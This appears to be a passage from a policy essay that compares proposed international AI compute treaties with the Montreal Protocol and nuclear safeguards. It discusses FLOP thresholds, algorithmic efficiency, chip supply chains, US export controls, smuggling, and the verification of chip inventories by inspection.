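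The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. They chose 10²⁴ because it is below the level at which they expect danger and leaves some room for better algorithms. It is also slightly below the compute used to train some good models of the time, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

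The table lists these thresholds in order. The last column gives the time 1,000 H100 chips would need to reach each one at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Training compute | What happens above it | Time for 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Regulation begins (Miotti) | 42 minutes |
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring begin (Scher and colleagues) | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | International laboratory only (Bilge); ban on further training of older models (Scher and colleagues) | 3 days |
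| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban (Miotti; Scher and colleagues) | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk (EU) | 9.5 months |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban until safeguards exist (Bilge) | 2 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting (California) | 8 years |

A ban also has to deal with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which have weights that are free to download. They consider it impractical to stop people from using these models, so they would limit only further training of them, to 10²³ FLOP. Miotti's stricter text prohibits possessing or using systems above its Moratorium Threshold, but no government could fully enforce this for weights already released.

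FLOP need a legal definition. Computers can store numbers with more or fewer digits, and operations on shorter numbers are faster. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reading would exclude most of the operations in a modern training run. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues count either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

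### Why a FLOP limit drifts

Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The treaty is a fair precedent for setting a numerical limit, but kilotons measure the explosion itself, while FLOP measure the computation that goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to use less of it.

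If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a result that needs *C* FLOP today will need *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. With a threefold improvement each year, developers could match a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today with 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. With a sixfold improvement each year, they would need only 10²⁶/216, or about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would still prohibit the first run but not the second.

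Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of how well successive language models predicted text. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction per year. The sixfold figure is slightly outside that range. But the data end in 2023, and predicting text is a poor stand-in for skills such as finding flaws in software, which have also benefited from newer kinds of training. Neither figure is therefore a reliable forecast for a particular dangerous ability.

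Progress is also uneven. According to Scher and colleagues, Ho's study attributes a 7.2-fold cut in required compute to a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A treaty body that had lowered its threshold on schedule would have had no warning of this jump.

As algorithms improve, small computers will soon be able to do work that now takes a cluster. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after three years less than one H100 could do what those 16 do today in the same time. For this reason, they want to restrict research on better algorithms. They argue that without such restrictions, monitoring data centres would eventually not be enough, and they don't think governments should monitor consumer computers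 even if they could.

*The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) concludes that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target". Skill also reduces the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, but by much less than algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given ability. The NRDC estimates that a highly skilled designer needs between a third and a half as much plutonium as an unskilled one for the same explosion. Algorithmic progress reduces compute requirements by about that proportion in a year or less. Physics also sets a minimum for plutonium, whereas nobody knows the minimum compute for a given ability.

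A fixed threshold has the opposite problem for companies. Training runs at the leading laboratories grew four- to fivefold each year up to 2024, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A threshold that at first catches only the largest developers will catch many ordinary ones a few years later. Those companies will ask for a higher threshold while safety advocates ask for a lower one. Both can be right, because the companies compare a run with others of its time and the safety advocates look at what the model can do.

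### Distillation and inference

Some techniques get around a training threshold even if algorithms stop improving. One is distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large model's answers. The small model gains some of the large model's ability without repeating the computation that produced it.

When a developer trains a small model on text written by a large one, little of the compute may count toward the limits, as a rough calculation shows. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes about six. If a model with a trillion weights writes 100 billion tokens, inference takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 10 billion weights on those tokens then takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the point at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by counting the compute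 used to generate synthetic training data, but the total in this example would still be far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

Distillation is better at spreading an ability than at creating a new one, and the small model usually remains weaker than its teacher. A ban on large training runs would therefore limit how capable the best teacher models could become. It would do little about models trained before the treaty, which developers could keep using to train smaller ones.

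The other technique is to spend more compute on inference. Since OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models do better at mathematics and programming when they use more operations per question, but training thresholds don't include those operations. Miotti's treaty addresses a related difficulty by listing new prompting techniques among the reasons its thresholds would have to fall.

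Scher and colleagues say their agreement would probably be enough if states adopted it soon, but that the growing use of inference could weaken it. They argue that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on both training and operation from the start, partly to prevent AI systems from running too fast. A cap on operation needs a different unit, because a deployed model has no final total of computation. The obvious choice is FLOP per second for each system, but inspectors would then have to know which chips were working on the same task.

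### How states revise the numbers

The Montreal Protocol has an unusually quick way to tighten its limits. Under Article 2(9), the parties can change the ozone-depleting potential (ODP) values or make deeper cuts in gases that the treaty already covers, without further ratification by national parliaments. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, according to the text reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

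The parties used this procedure in London on 29 June 1990 to replace the required halving of CFCs with a phase-out. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) entered into force on 7 March 1991. The parties also adopted an amendment on 29 June to add new chemicals to the treaty. Amendments need ratification, so this one took effect only in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it. After the Copenhagen meeting of 1992, the new limits appeared in the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* in place of the original text.

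States accepted this advance commitment partly because the evidence came from bodies they had set up together. At assessments held every four years, separate expert panels advise them on the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of alternatives. Delegates could still argue about dates, but they shared an account of the damage and of what industry could replace.

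The NPT is far harder to change. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's board at the time. It then binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have never amended the treaty. The IAEA can revise the kilogram values without an amendment because they are not in the treaty's text, but under the standard safeguards agreement, an addition to the list of safeguarded materials takes effect for a state only when that state accepts it. Neptunium-237 can sustain a fission chain reaction but is not on the list, so since 1999 the IAEA has monitored it through voluntary exchanges of letters with the states concerned.

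A compute treaty would need a procedure closer to the ozone one, but faster. The Protocol's assessments are four years apart, and over that time a threefold annual improvement would compound to a factor of 81. Miotti proposes a conference at least once a year to review the thresholds, and an international agency that would later take over adjusting them. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The council would initially consist of only the United States and China, and either country could veto the change. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP thresholds but leaves the decision to a majority of a 15-member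 council.

The majority vote makes it easier to keep a threshold up to date, but it could impose a stricter limit on the United States or China, which might then leave. The veto avoids that but risks deadlock, which does more harm to a FLOP limit than to a limit on a gas. If the parties to the Montreal Protocol fail to agree on a new limit for CFCs, the old one stays as strict as before, whereas better algorithms will loosen an old compute threshold every month. One remedy would be to lower the threshold automatically each year unless the council voted to stop. During a deadlock, these reductions would roughly offset the improvement in algorithms, although their size would still be a guess.

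### Negotiated lines

Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states drew the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology through political, legal and technical negotiation, and did not simply derive it from physics. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, is answering a claim close to Klyman and Piliero's, that nuclear technology has a hard line between these uses and AI does not. Most proliferation crises, Röhrlich writes, were disputes over where that line was. States adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones.

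The safeguards rules support the argument. A state without nuclear weapons may remove uranium from safeguards to fuel a naval reactor, a military use, if it promises not to use the uranium in explosives. The state and the IAEA must agree on arrangements for the period when safeguards do not apply. The same uranium would be under safeguards in a power station. The treatment differs because the standard agreement leaves room for military uses other than explosives, not because of anything about the isotope.

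The lack of a natural line is therefore a weak objection to a FLOP threshold, since the nuclear regime has worked for decades with numbers that experts consider rough or even wrong. But physics limited the disagreement over nuclear thresholds. The IAEA and its harshest critics differ by a factor of about eight over what amount of plutonium is significant, and the answer changes little from one decade to the next. Compute proposals and laws impose duties starting anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 100,000, and any threshold states chose would start to go out of date as soon as they signed.

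## Who makes the controlled item, and what can replace it

A government can enforce a limit on training runs by monitoring everyone who owns enough chips to break it, or by controlling the few companies that make the chips. Controlling the producers is easier when there are few of them, their plants are hard to hide, and no other company can supply their customers. The last condition is usually the least likely to hold. Closing a company that makes 90 per cent of a product cuts supply by 90 per cent only if its competitors can't expand.

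### DuPont and the CFC producers

In the mid-1980s about twenty chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs outside the communist countries. The largest was DuPont, an American company with about a quarter of the world market. But CFCs were easy to make from common chemicals, and India and China expanded their production in the years after the treaty. Other producers could have replaced DuPont, but they mostly didn't, because the treaty restricted trade with countries outside it and customers moved to other products.

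DuPont promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. For the next decade it argued that the evidence was insufficient. Around 1980 it cut back its research on alternatives, which would have cost several times as much as CFCs and so had few likely buyers. In September 1986 it supported international limits, partly to protect itself from foreign competition. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while most European governments had not, and American producers expected further US rules that their foreign competitors would escape.

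After governments signed the Montreal Protocol, DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out of CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later a panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well as the Antarctic, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs then brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell HFCs and related gases to many of the same customers.

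The prospect of selling substitutes, often given as DuPont's reason for backing the treaty, explains why the company could afford to stop making CFCs. It explains the timing less well, because DuPont resisted a phase-out for six months after the treaty had begun to create a market for substitutes.

### Was Montreal an easy case?

In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post marking the Montreal Protocol's anniversary, Dlal called it one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter objected that the Protocol was a poor guide to harder problems such as AI, because the ozone problem had been exceptionally easy. The commenter noted that the industry was concentrated, there were very few plants, and the substitutes were simple.

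Replacing CFCs looks easier in hindsight than it did in 1987. No company was then selling HFC-134a, which later replaced CFC-12 as a refrigerant. Companies had to design factories for it, test whether it was toxic and find new oils for the compressors, and the first commercial plants opened only around 1990. Electronics companies thought they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, but within a few years many had learned to clean the boards with water or solder them in a way that needed no cleaning. The limits on CFCs came before this research and made it worth paying for.

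The objection is stronger if it is narrowed to whether anyone can estimate when a substitute will be ready. By 1986 DuPont could say that alternatives were about five years away if there was a market for them, because chemists knew which molecules to try. Customers wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and did not care which gas they used. Nobody can make a similar estimate for an AI system with the leading models' abilities but not their dangers, because the ability customers pay for is often the dangerous one.

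Another commenter in the thread replied that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading laboratories in a single country, so pausing them for a while would not be very hard. That now looks too simple, because the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind the American ones, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. During an American pause, Chinese developers would soon catch up unless they paused too or could not get the chips.

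### Enrichment plants and their parts

Four wholly or partly state-owned groups sell nearly all the enriched uranium that power stations use: Rosatom in Russia, Urenco in western Europe, Orano in France and CNNC in China. Only about a dozen states can enrich uranium. Even fewer run large reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel. Britain closed its last one in 2022. Japan began building one in 1993 and has postponed its completion more than twenty times.

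Because there are so few enrichment plants, a state that wants only electricity can buy its fuel, and other governments treat a new plant as a possible warning sign. The main suppliers rarely sell the technology, so a state that wants its own plant usually has to assemble it from parts and tools. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists the ones that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as high-strength metals and precision machine tools. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Doyle, which found between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item on the list.

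*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses the same numbers to argue that the AI supply chain, where many steps have only one to three companies, is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. But Doyle counted the makers of parts and tools, not of enriched uranium, so the fair comparison is with the makers of chip-making tools, which are far more concentrated. Enriched uranium comes from about as few sellers as AI chips do.

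The lower end of Doyle's range matters more than the upper end, because a centrifuge programme needs many of the listed items at once and the scarcest one can delay it. But even with six manufacturers, one careless licensing office may let the item through.

### Lithography, fabrication, memory and design

Sastry and colleagues note that AI chip production is most concentrated at extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes and which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think that manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV, but with a large loss of efficiency. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy the machines, already makes fairly advanced processors with older equipment.

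AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor quickly. According to the notes to the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, two or three companies dominate HBM production, and most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

| Product | Main producers | What makes them hard or easy to replace |
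|---|---|---|
| CFCs, mid-1980s | About 20 companies; DuPont had a quarter of the market | Simple chemistry, so new producers could enter |
| Enriched uranium for power stations | Four groups | A new plant takes years and attracts attention |
| Dual-use nuclear parts and tools | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item | Varies by item; most have many ordinary buyers |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML alone | Decades of development |
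| Contract manufacturing of advanced chips | TSMC about 90 per cent in 2020, Samsung the rest | Needs scarce machines and long experience |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two or three companies | A Chinese company has begun production, with many defects |
| Graphics chips for data centres | Nvidia over 90 per cent in the early 2020s | Large customers can design their own |

Chip design is the easiest of these steps to enter. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, but TSMC manufactures those too, so Nvidia's competitors do little to add suppliers at the steps that have the fewest.

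Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres. Controls at the factory could therefore leave nearly all other electronics alone.

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would by default approve sales of AI chips between member states, but not sales of the machines that make them. A chip is useful for a few years, whereas a factory can keep making chips for many. The drafters worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. For similar reasons, nuclear suppliers sell reactor fuel much more readily than enrichment plants.

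### Chinese production in late 2026

China has companies at most of these steps, but they are behind. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3 memory, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable. Huawei depends on SMIC to make its AI processors, and the best Chinese chips are still well behind the leading ones and in short supply.

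China therefore relies heavily on foreign chips. The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in the ChinaTalk newsletter, puts the rented share at about a fifth of the total, and at a third (about 1.2 million H100s) of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

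These estimates are rough. In April ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third of all Chinese compute, but later lowered the figure after building a new model. Still, all the estimates suggest that Chinese developers would lose a great deal if they had to use only domestic chips.

### Substitutes for frontier compute

Developers can partly replace leading chips with larger numbers of worse ones, or with better algorithms. HFC-134a replaced a CFC in refrigerators without destroying ozone, but neither of these substitutes avoids the danger. A better algorithm, for example, produces the same model, with the same dangers, from fewer chips.

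Uranium enrichment is a closer precedent. The first large plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumped uranium gas through thousands of barriers and needed enormous buildings and as much electricity as a city. Centrifuges do the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity. They made nuclear fuel cheaper, but also made secret plants smaller and harder to find. Better algorithms have a similar effect on data centres.

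Chinese developers show how far substitution for chips can go. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If the compute used in training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the effective compute behind the best models grows about 13.5-fold a year. A developer with a sixteenth of the compute would be about 13 months behind, twice the gap that 80,000 Hours reports. The calculation is crude, because a country's total does not show how much went into any one model, and Chinese developers can train on the answers of American models. Still, it suggests that a shortage of chips delays them by less than the difference in compute alone would imply.

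Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, who can use the gains to train more capable models. Those developers will therefore probably continue to produce the leading models. Chip controls would then still affect who gets a new ability first, though they could not keep it from others for long. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that its proposals would be much less useful if large algorithmic improvements broke the link between compute and capability, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

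Narrow models look more like a substitute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. It does one job better than any general model of its time, and it can't write software or commit fraud. A treaty that stopped large general models could still allow many systems like it. But a narrow model can be dangerous in its own field. Sastry and colleagues warn that a successor trained on biological data might help someone identify new pathogens. For this reason, President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

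The other possible substitute is the models that already exist. An AI Frontiers essay argues against controls on the grounds that if free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to amass controlled chips, and controlling the leading ones will achieve less. If so, a limit on new training would also cost the economy less than its opponents fear, because most businesses could keep using the models they have. But criminals could also keep using the abilities those models already provide.

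A limit on training would affect Nvidia less than the companies that train the leading models. The draft on If Anyone Builds It would let factories keep making AI chips for permitted uses under monitoring, so Nvidia could keep part of its market, much as DuPont did. A laboratory whose customers pay for the best available model would have no obvious replacement to sell them. If monitoring and anti-smuggling measures proved infeasible, the draft would end AI chip production. Nvidia would then lose far more than DuPont did, because AI chips are most of its business.

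### American export rules

The United States first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. A year later it tightened them to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system with country caps, but it never took effect. In late 2025 President Trump loosened the controls by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced chip that computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory.

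The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned that decision into a rule in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) says officials will consider exports of the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, as before. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait. It may send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test samples. Officials still presume refusal for faster chips.

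Reuters reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But according to Hindustan Times, Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, though a large number of H200s are said to be in Hong Kong. An American licence therefore does not mean that a chip has reached a Chinese data centre.

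In November BIS issued an interim final rule on rented compute. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips since 19 November if they know that a data centre anywhere abroad will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The rule can cover chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre must get permission if it starts renting restricted amounts of compute to Chinese companies, even if it bought its chips lawfully for another purpose.

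ChinaTalk calculates that a licence is needed for more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 38 days. The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to compete with the largest American models, but it would not keep them below the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

The rule's effect depends on enforcement. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or stop. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, expects a big shift even with "half-hearted enforcement". ChinaTalk is less sure the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them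 firmly, and expects something in between.

These controls have a different aim from a treaty limit. BIS says it wants to preserve American technological superiority, and American companies may buy as many chips as they can get. Mint suggests these companies may take over the overseas capacity that Chinese customers have to give up. The world would then have as much AI compute as before, and the largest training runs could grow even bigger.

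### Smuggling

All three systems have leaked. After industrial countries stopped producing CFCs for their own use in the mid-1990s, millions of cars and refrigerators still needed the gases, and factories in Russia and the developing world continued to make them. Estimates of the illegal trade reach tens of thousands of tonnes a year, compared with more than a million tonnes of legal production a decade earlier. The smuggling kept old equipment in use and took sales from companies that had invested in substitutes. But the damage was proportional to the amount smuggled, so a leak of a few per cent delayed the ozone layer's recovery without undoing the treaty.

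Much smaller quantities matter in the nuclear case. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s and helped it enrich uranium for its bombs. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and his associates sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya gave up its programme before it had a working plant, while Iran and North Korea went on to build large ones. Sales to just three countries over about fifteen years changed the politics of two regions. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded by requiring every state to control exports of such goods.

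Reuters reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If half of that money paid for chips at $40,000 each, it would have bought about 31,000, which in one cluster could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s.

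Whether leaks on this scale defeat a control depends on the control's purpose. Chips spread among hundreds of small buyers add to China's total without making a very large training run possible, and the United States keeps a big lead. But under a treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one diverted shipment of a thousand chips would be enough for a forbidden run every month, so the treaty could not withstand the leaks that the Montreal Protocol survived.

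### Rival supply chains

Export controls also encourage target countries to make the product themselves. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting China off from chips gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would eventually leave the United States with less to control. China already shows signs of doing this. Alibaba expects to train more of its models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and the Chinese government has turned away the H200, accepting a shortage now to give domestic producers customers.

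The United States has lost a dominant position of this kind before. In the early 1970s it sold nearly all the enriched uranium used by power stations outside the communist countries. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked. Western European governments, which already disliked depending on one supplier, were building their own plants, and customers moved to these new suppliers. The shift did limited damage to non-proliferation because the new suppliers were American allies and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A Chinese chip industry, by contrast, would have no reason to apply American export rules.

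AI Frontiers is probably right that American export controls can only delay China, although CXMT's trouble with 2022-era memory suggests that the delay could last several years. An agreement that included China would be less vulnerable because it would require only that the world's producers be few enough to inspect, not that they all be friendly to Washington. China's advanced production depends on a few companies, such as SMIC and CXMT, and inspectors could cover their plants as well as TSMC's if Beijing let them in.

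## Monitoring by declaration and inspection

Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they ask its government to declare what it has and then look for contradictions. This works even against a dishonest government, because a detailed false declaration gives inspectors many figures to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of Russian missiles. If Russia declared only its total, outsiders would need to know about many of its bases to prove the figure false, but if it declared a number for each base, a visit to one might be enough. The method is better suited to a treaty that limits how many chips a country has than to one that limits what the chips compute.

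### Nuclear material accountancy

Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state tells the IAEA which nuclear facilities it has, how they are laid out and how material moves through them. Inspectors check the layout during and after construction, partly to rule out hidden rooms. Each facility has one or more "material balance areas", and the operator records everything that enters or leaves them. Periodically, the operator measures all the material in the area and compares the result with the books. The IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for:

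material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store starts with 500 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg. The books show 450 kg, so if the operator finds 447 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

When the material comes as countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Plants that process powders and liquids almost always have a difference, because no measurement is exact and some material stays in the equipment.

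In a large plant, the measurement error can exceed the amount inspectors are looking for. For plutonium reprocessing plants, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent, expressed as one standard deviation. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An operator who stole one significant quantity would change the balance by a tenth of a standard deviation.

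If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they have to ignore any shortfall below about 1.64 standard deviations, or 132 kg. To give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, a real loss would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 263 kg or 33 significant quantities.

Real plants come close to this size. Japan's unfinished reprocessing plant at Rokkasho would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to the campaign group SRS Watch (2023), so a 1 per cent error would be 66 kg. The problem was already known in the 1970s. PNNL, an American government laboratory, says that the volume of material planned for the Barnwell plant in South Carolina made it hard to meet the IAEA's detection goals.

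Operators could reduce the error by measuring more often. A monthly balance at the 8-tonne plant would cover about 670 kg, with a standard deviation of 6.7 kg, so inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss of 22 kg. But checking the inventory of a large plant can take ten inspectors one or two weeks and usually stops production. An operator who took 2 kg a month could also stay within the monthly error and have 24 kg after a year.

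### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Because the balance alone cannot detect a small theft, the IAEA also monitors the material it has measured. Inspectors close containers with seals that show whether anyone has opened them. If they find the same seal intact at the next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement. The agency uses cameras for a similar purpose in places where people cannot safely work. Baker reports that around 2019 and 2020 the agency checked about 25,000 seals and carried out about 2,900 inspections a year.

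Inspectors also make their own measurements. They quickly weigh or scan many containers to catch an operator who has emptied a few, and they precisely measure a random sample to catch one who has taken a little from each. They aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

The IAEA's glossary lists several ways to defeat these checks, such as replacing real fuel with dummy fuel or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Visits at short notice leave less time for either. If the figures still don't agree, inspectors can ask for an explanation, repeat their measurements or request wider access. The agency can report a state to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify that the material is still in peaceful use, even without proof that any was diverted to make a bomb, so a government gains little by refusing access.

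### Counting chips

Chips are countable, like fuel assemblies, so an inspector can check a declared number with almost no measurement error. The inspector takes the operator's list of serial numbers, picks some at random and asks to see those chips. If a share *p* of the declared chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips on a declared list are missing and an inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The chance is about the same whether the list has 50,000 chips or 5 million.

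The number of missing chips matters more than the percentage, though. One per cent of 5 million chips is 50,000, while 1,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Inspectors would have to check about 15,000 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that 1,000 were missing from 5 million.

Baker does a similar calculation for a much larger stock of 2.5 billion chips. Inspectors would need to examine 58,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that 100,000 were missing, or 580,000 a year to detect that 10,000 were missing. Baker estimates that the IAEA's yearly inventories already involve about 140,000 items, so the chip inspections would range from fewer items than that to about four times as many. But if a violation required only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 5.8 million a year.

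Chips fail and operators replace them, so a missing chip need not mean a violation. Inspectors would need records of repairs and disposals. They would also have to stop operators from moving chips between sites ahead of an inspection. Baker suggests requiring each site to keep newly arrived chips for a minimum period, as the IAEA requires for some nuclear material.

Random checks cannot find chips that were never on the list. A government could understate a factory's output, run a secret factory or pretend to have destroyed old chips. Baker suggests putting instruments on the production machines, tracking purchases of materials and having inspectors watch the destruction of chips.

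Another of Baker's suggestions, monitoring factory exits, would work less well for chips. Under two arms treaties, American and Soviet monitors lived beside a few of each other's missile factories and examined anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. An H100 processor is the size of a large postage stamp, and a standard carrier of 25 silicon wafers can hold more than 1,000 such processors. But anyone who smuggled out the wafers would need high-bandwidth memory and specialised packaging, which few plants can provide.

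### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, Iraq declared its research reactors to the IAEA, whose inspectors checked them regularly and found the declared uranium in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. The agency learned how far the work had gone only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had also planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor but, according to Baker, dropped the plan after coalition bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

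The agreement with Iraq covered declared facilities and gave inspectors little power to look anywhere else. It followed a template from the early 1970s. Historians cited by Baker say the template's negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and thought few states could build all the plants they would need. The negotiators also believed governments would not accept inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere.

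After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as taking samples from surfaces to find traces of nuclear material. In 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol, under which states also declare uranium mines, centrifuge factories and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also take samples elsewhere to resolve a question, subject to some conditions. But each state has to adopt the protocol separately, and many have not.

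A compute treaty could give inspectors these wider powers from the start, but they would have less evidence to find. Chips leave no residue comparable to the uranium traces that can remain at a centrifuge plant long after the machines are gone. If an operator moved the chips before inspectors arrived, the inspectors might find an empty building with a large power connection.

### How well nuclear verification has worked

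Baker reviewed three families of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each family has had no known major failure. Some weaker, earlier systems failed. IAEA safeguards without an Additional Protocol missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, though none of these countries built a bomb.

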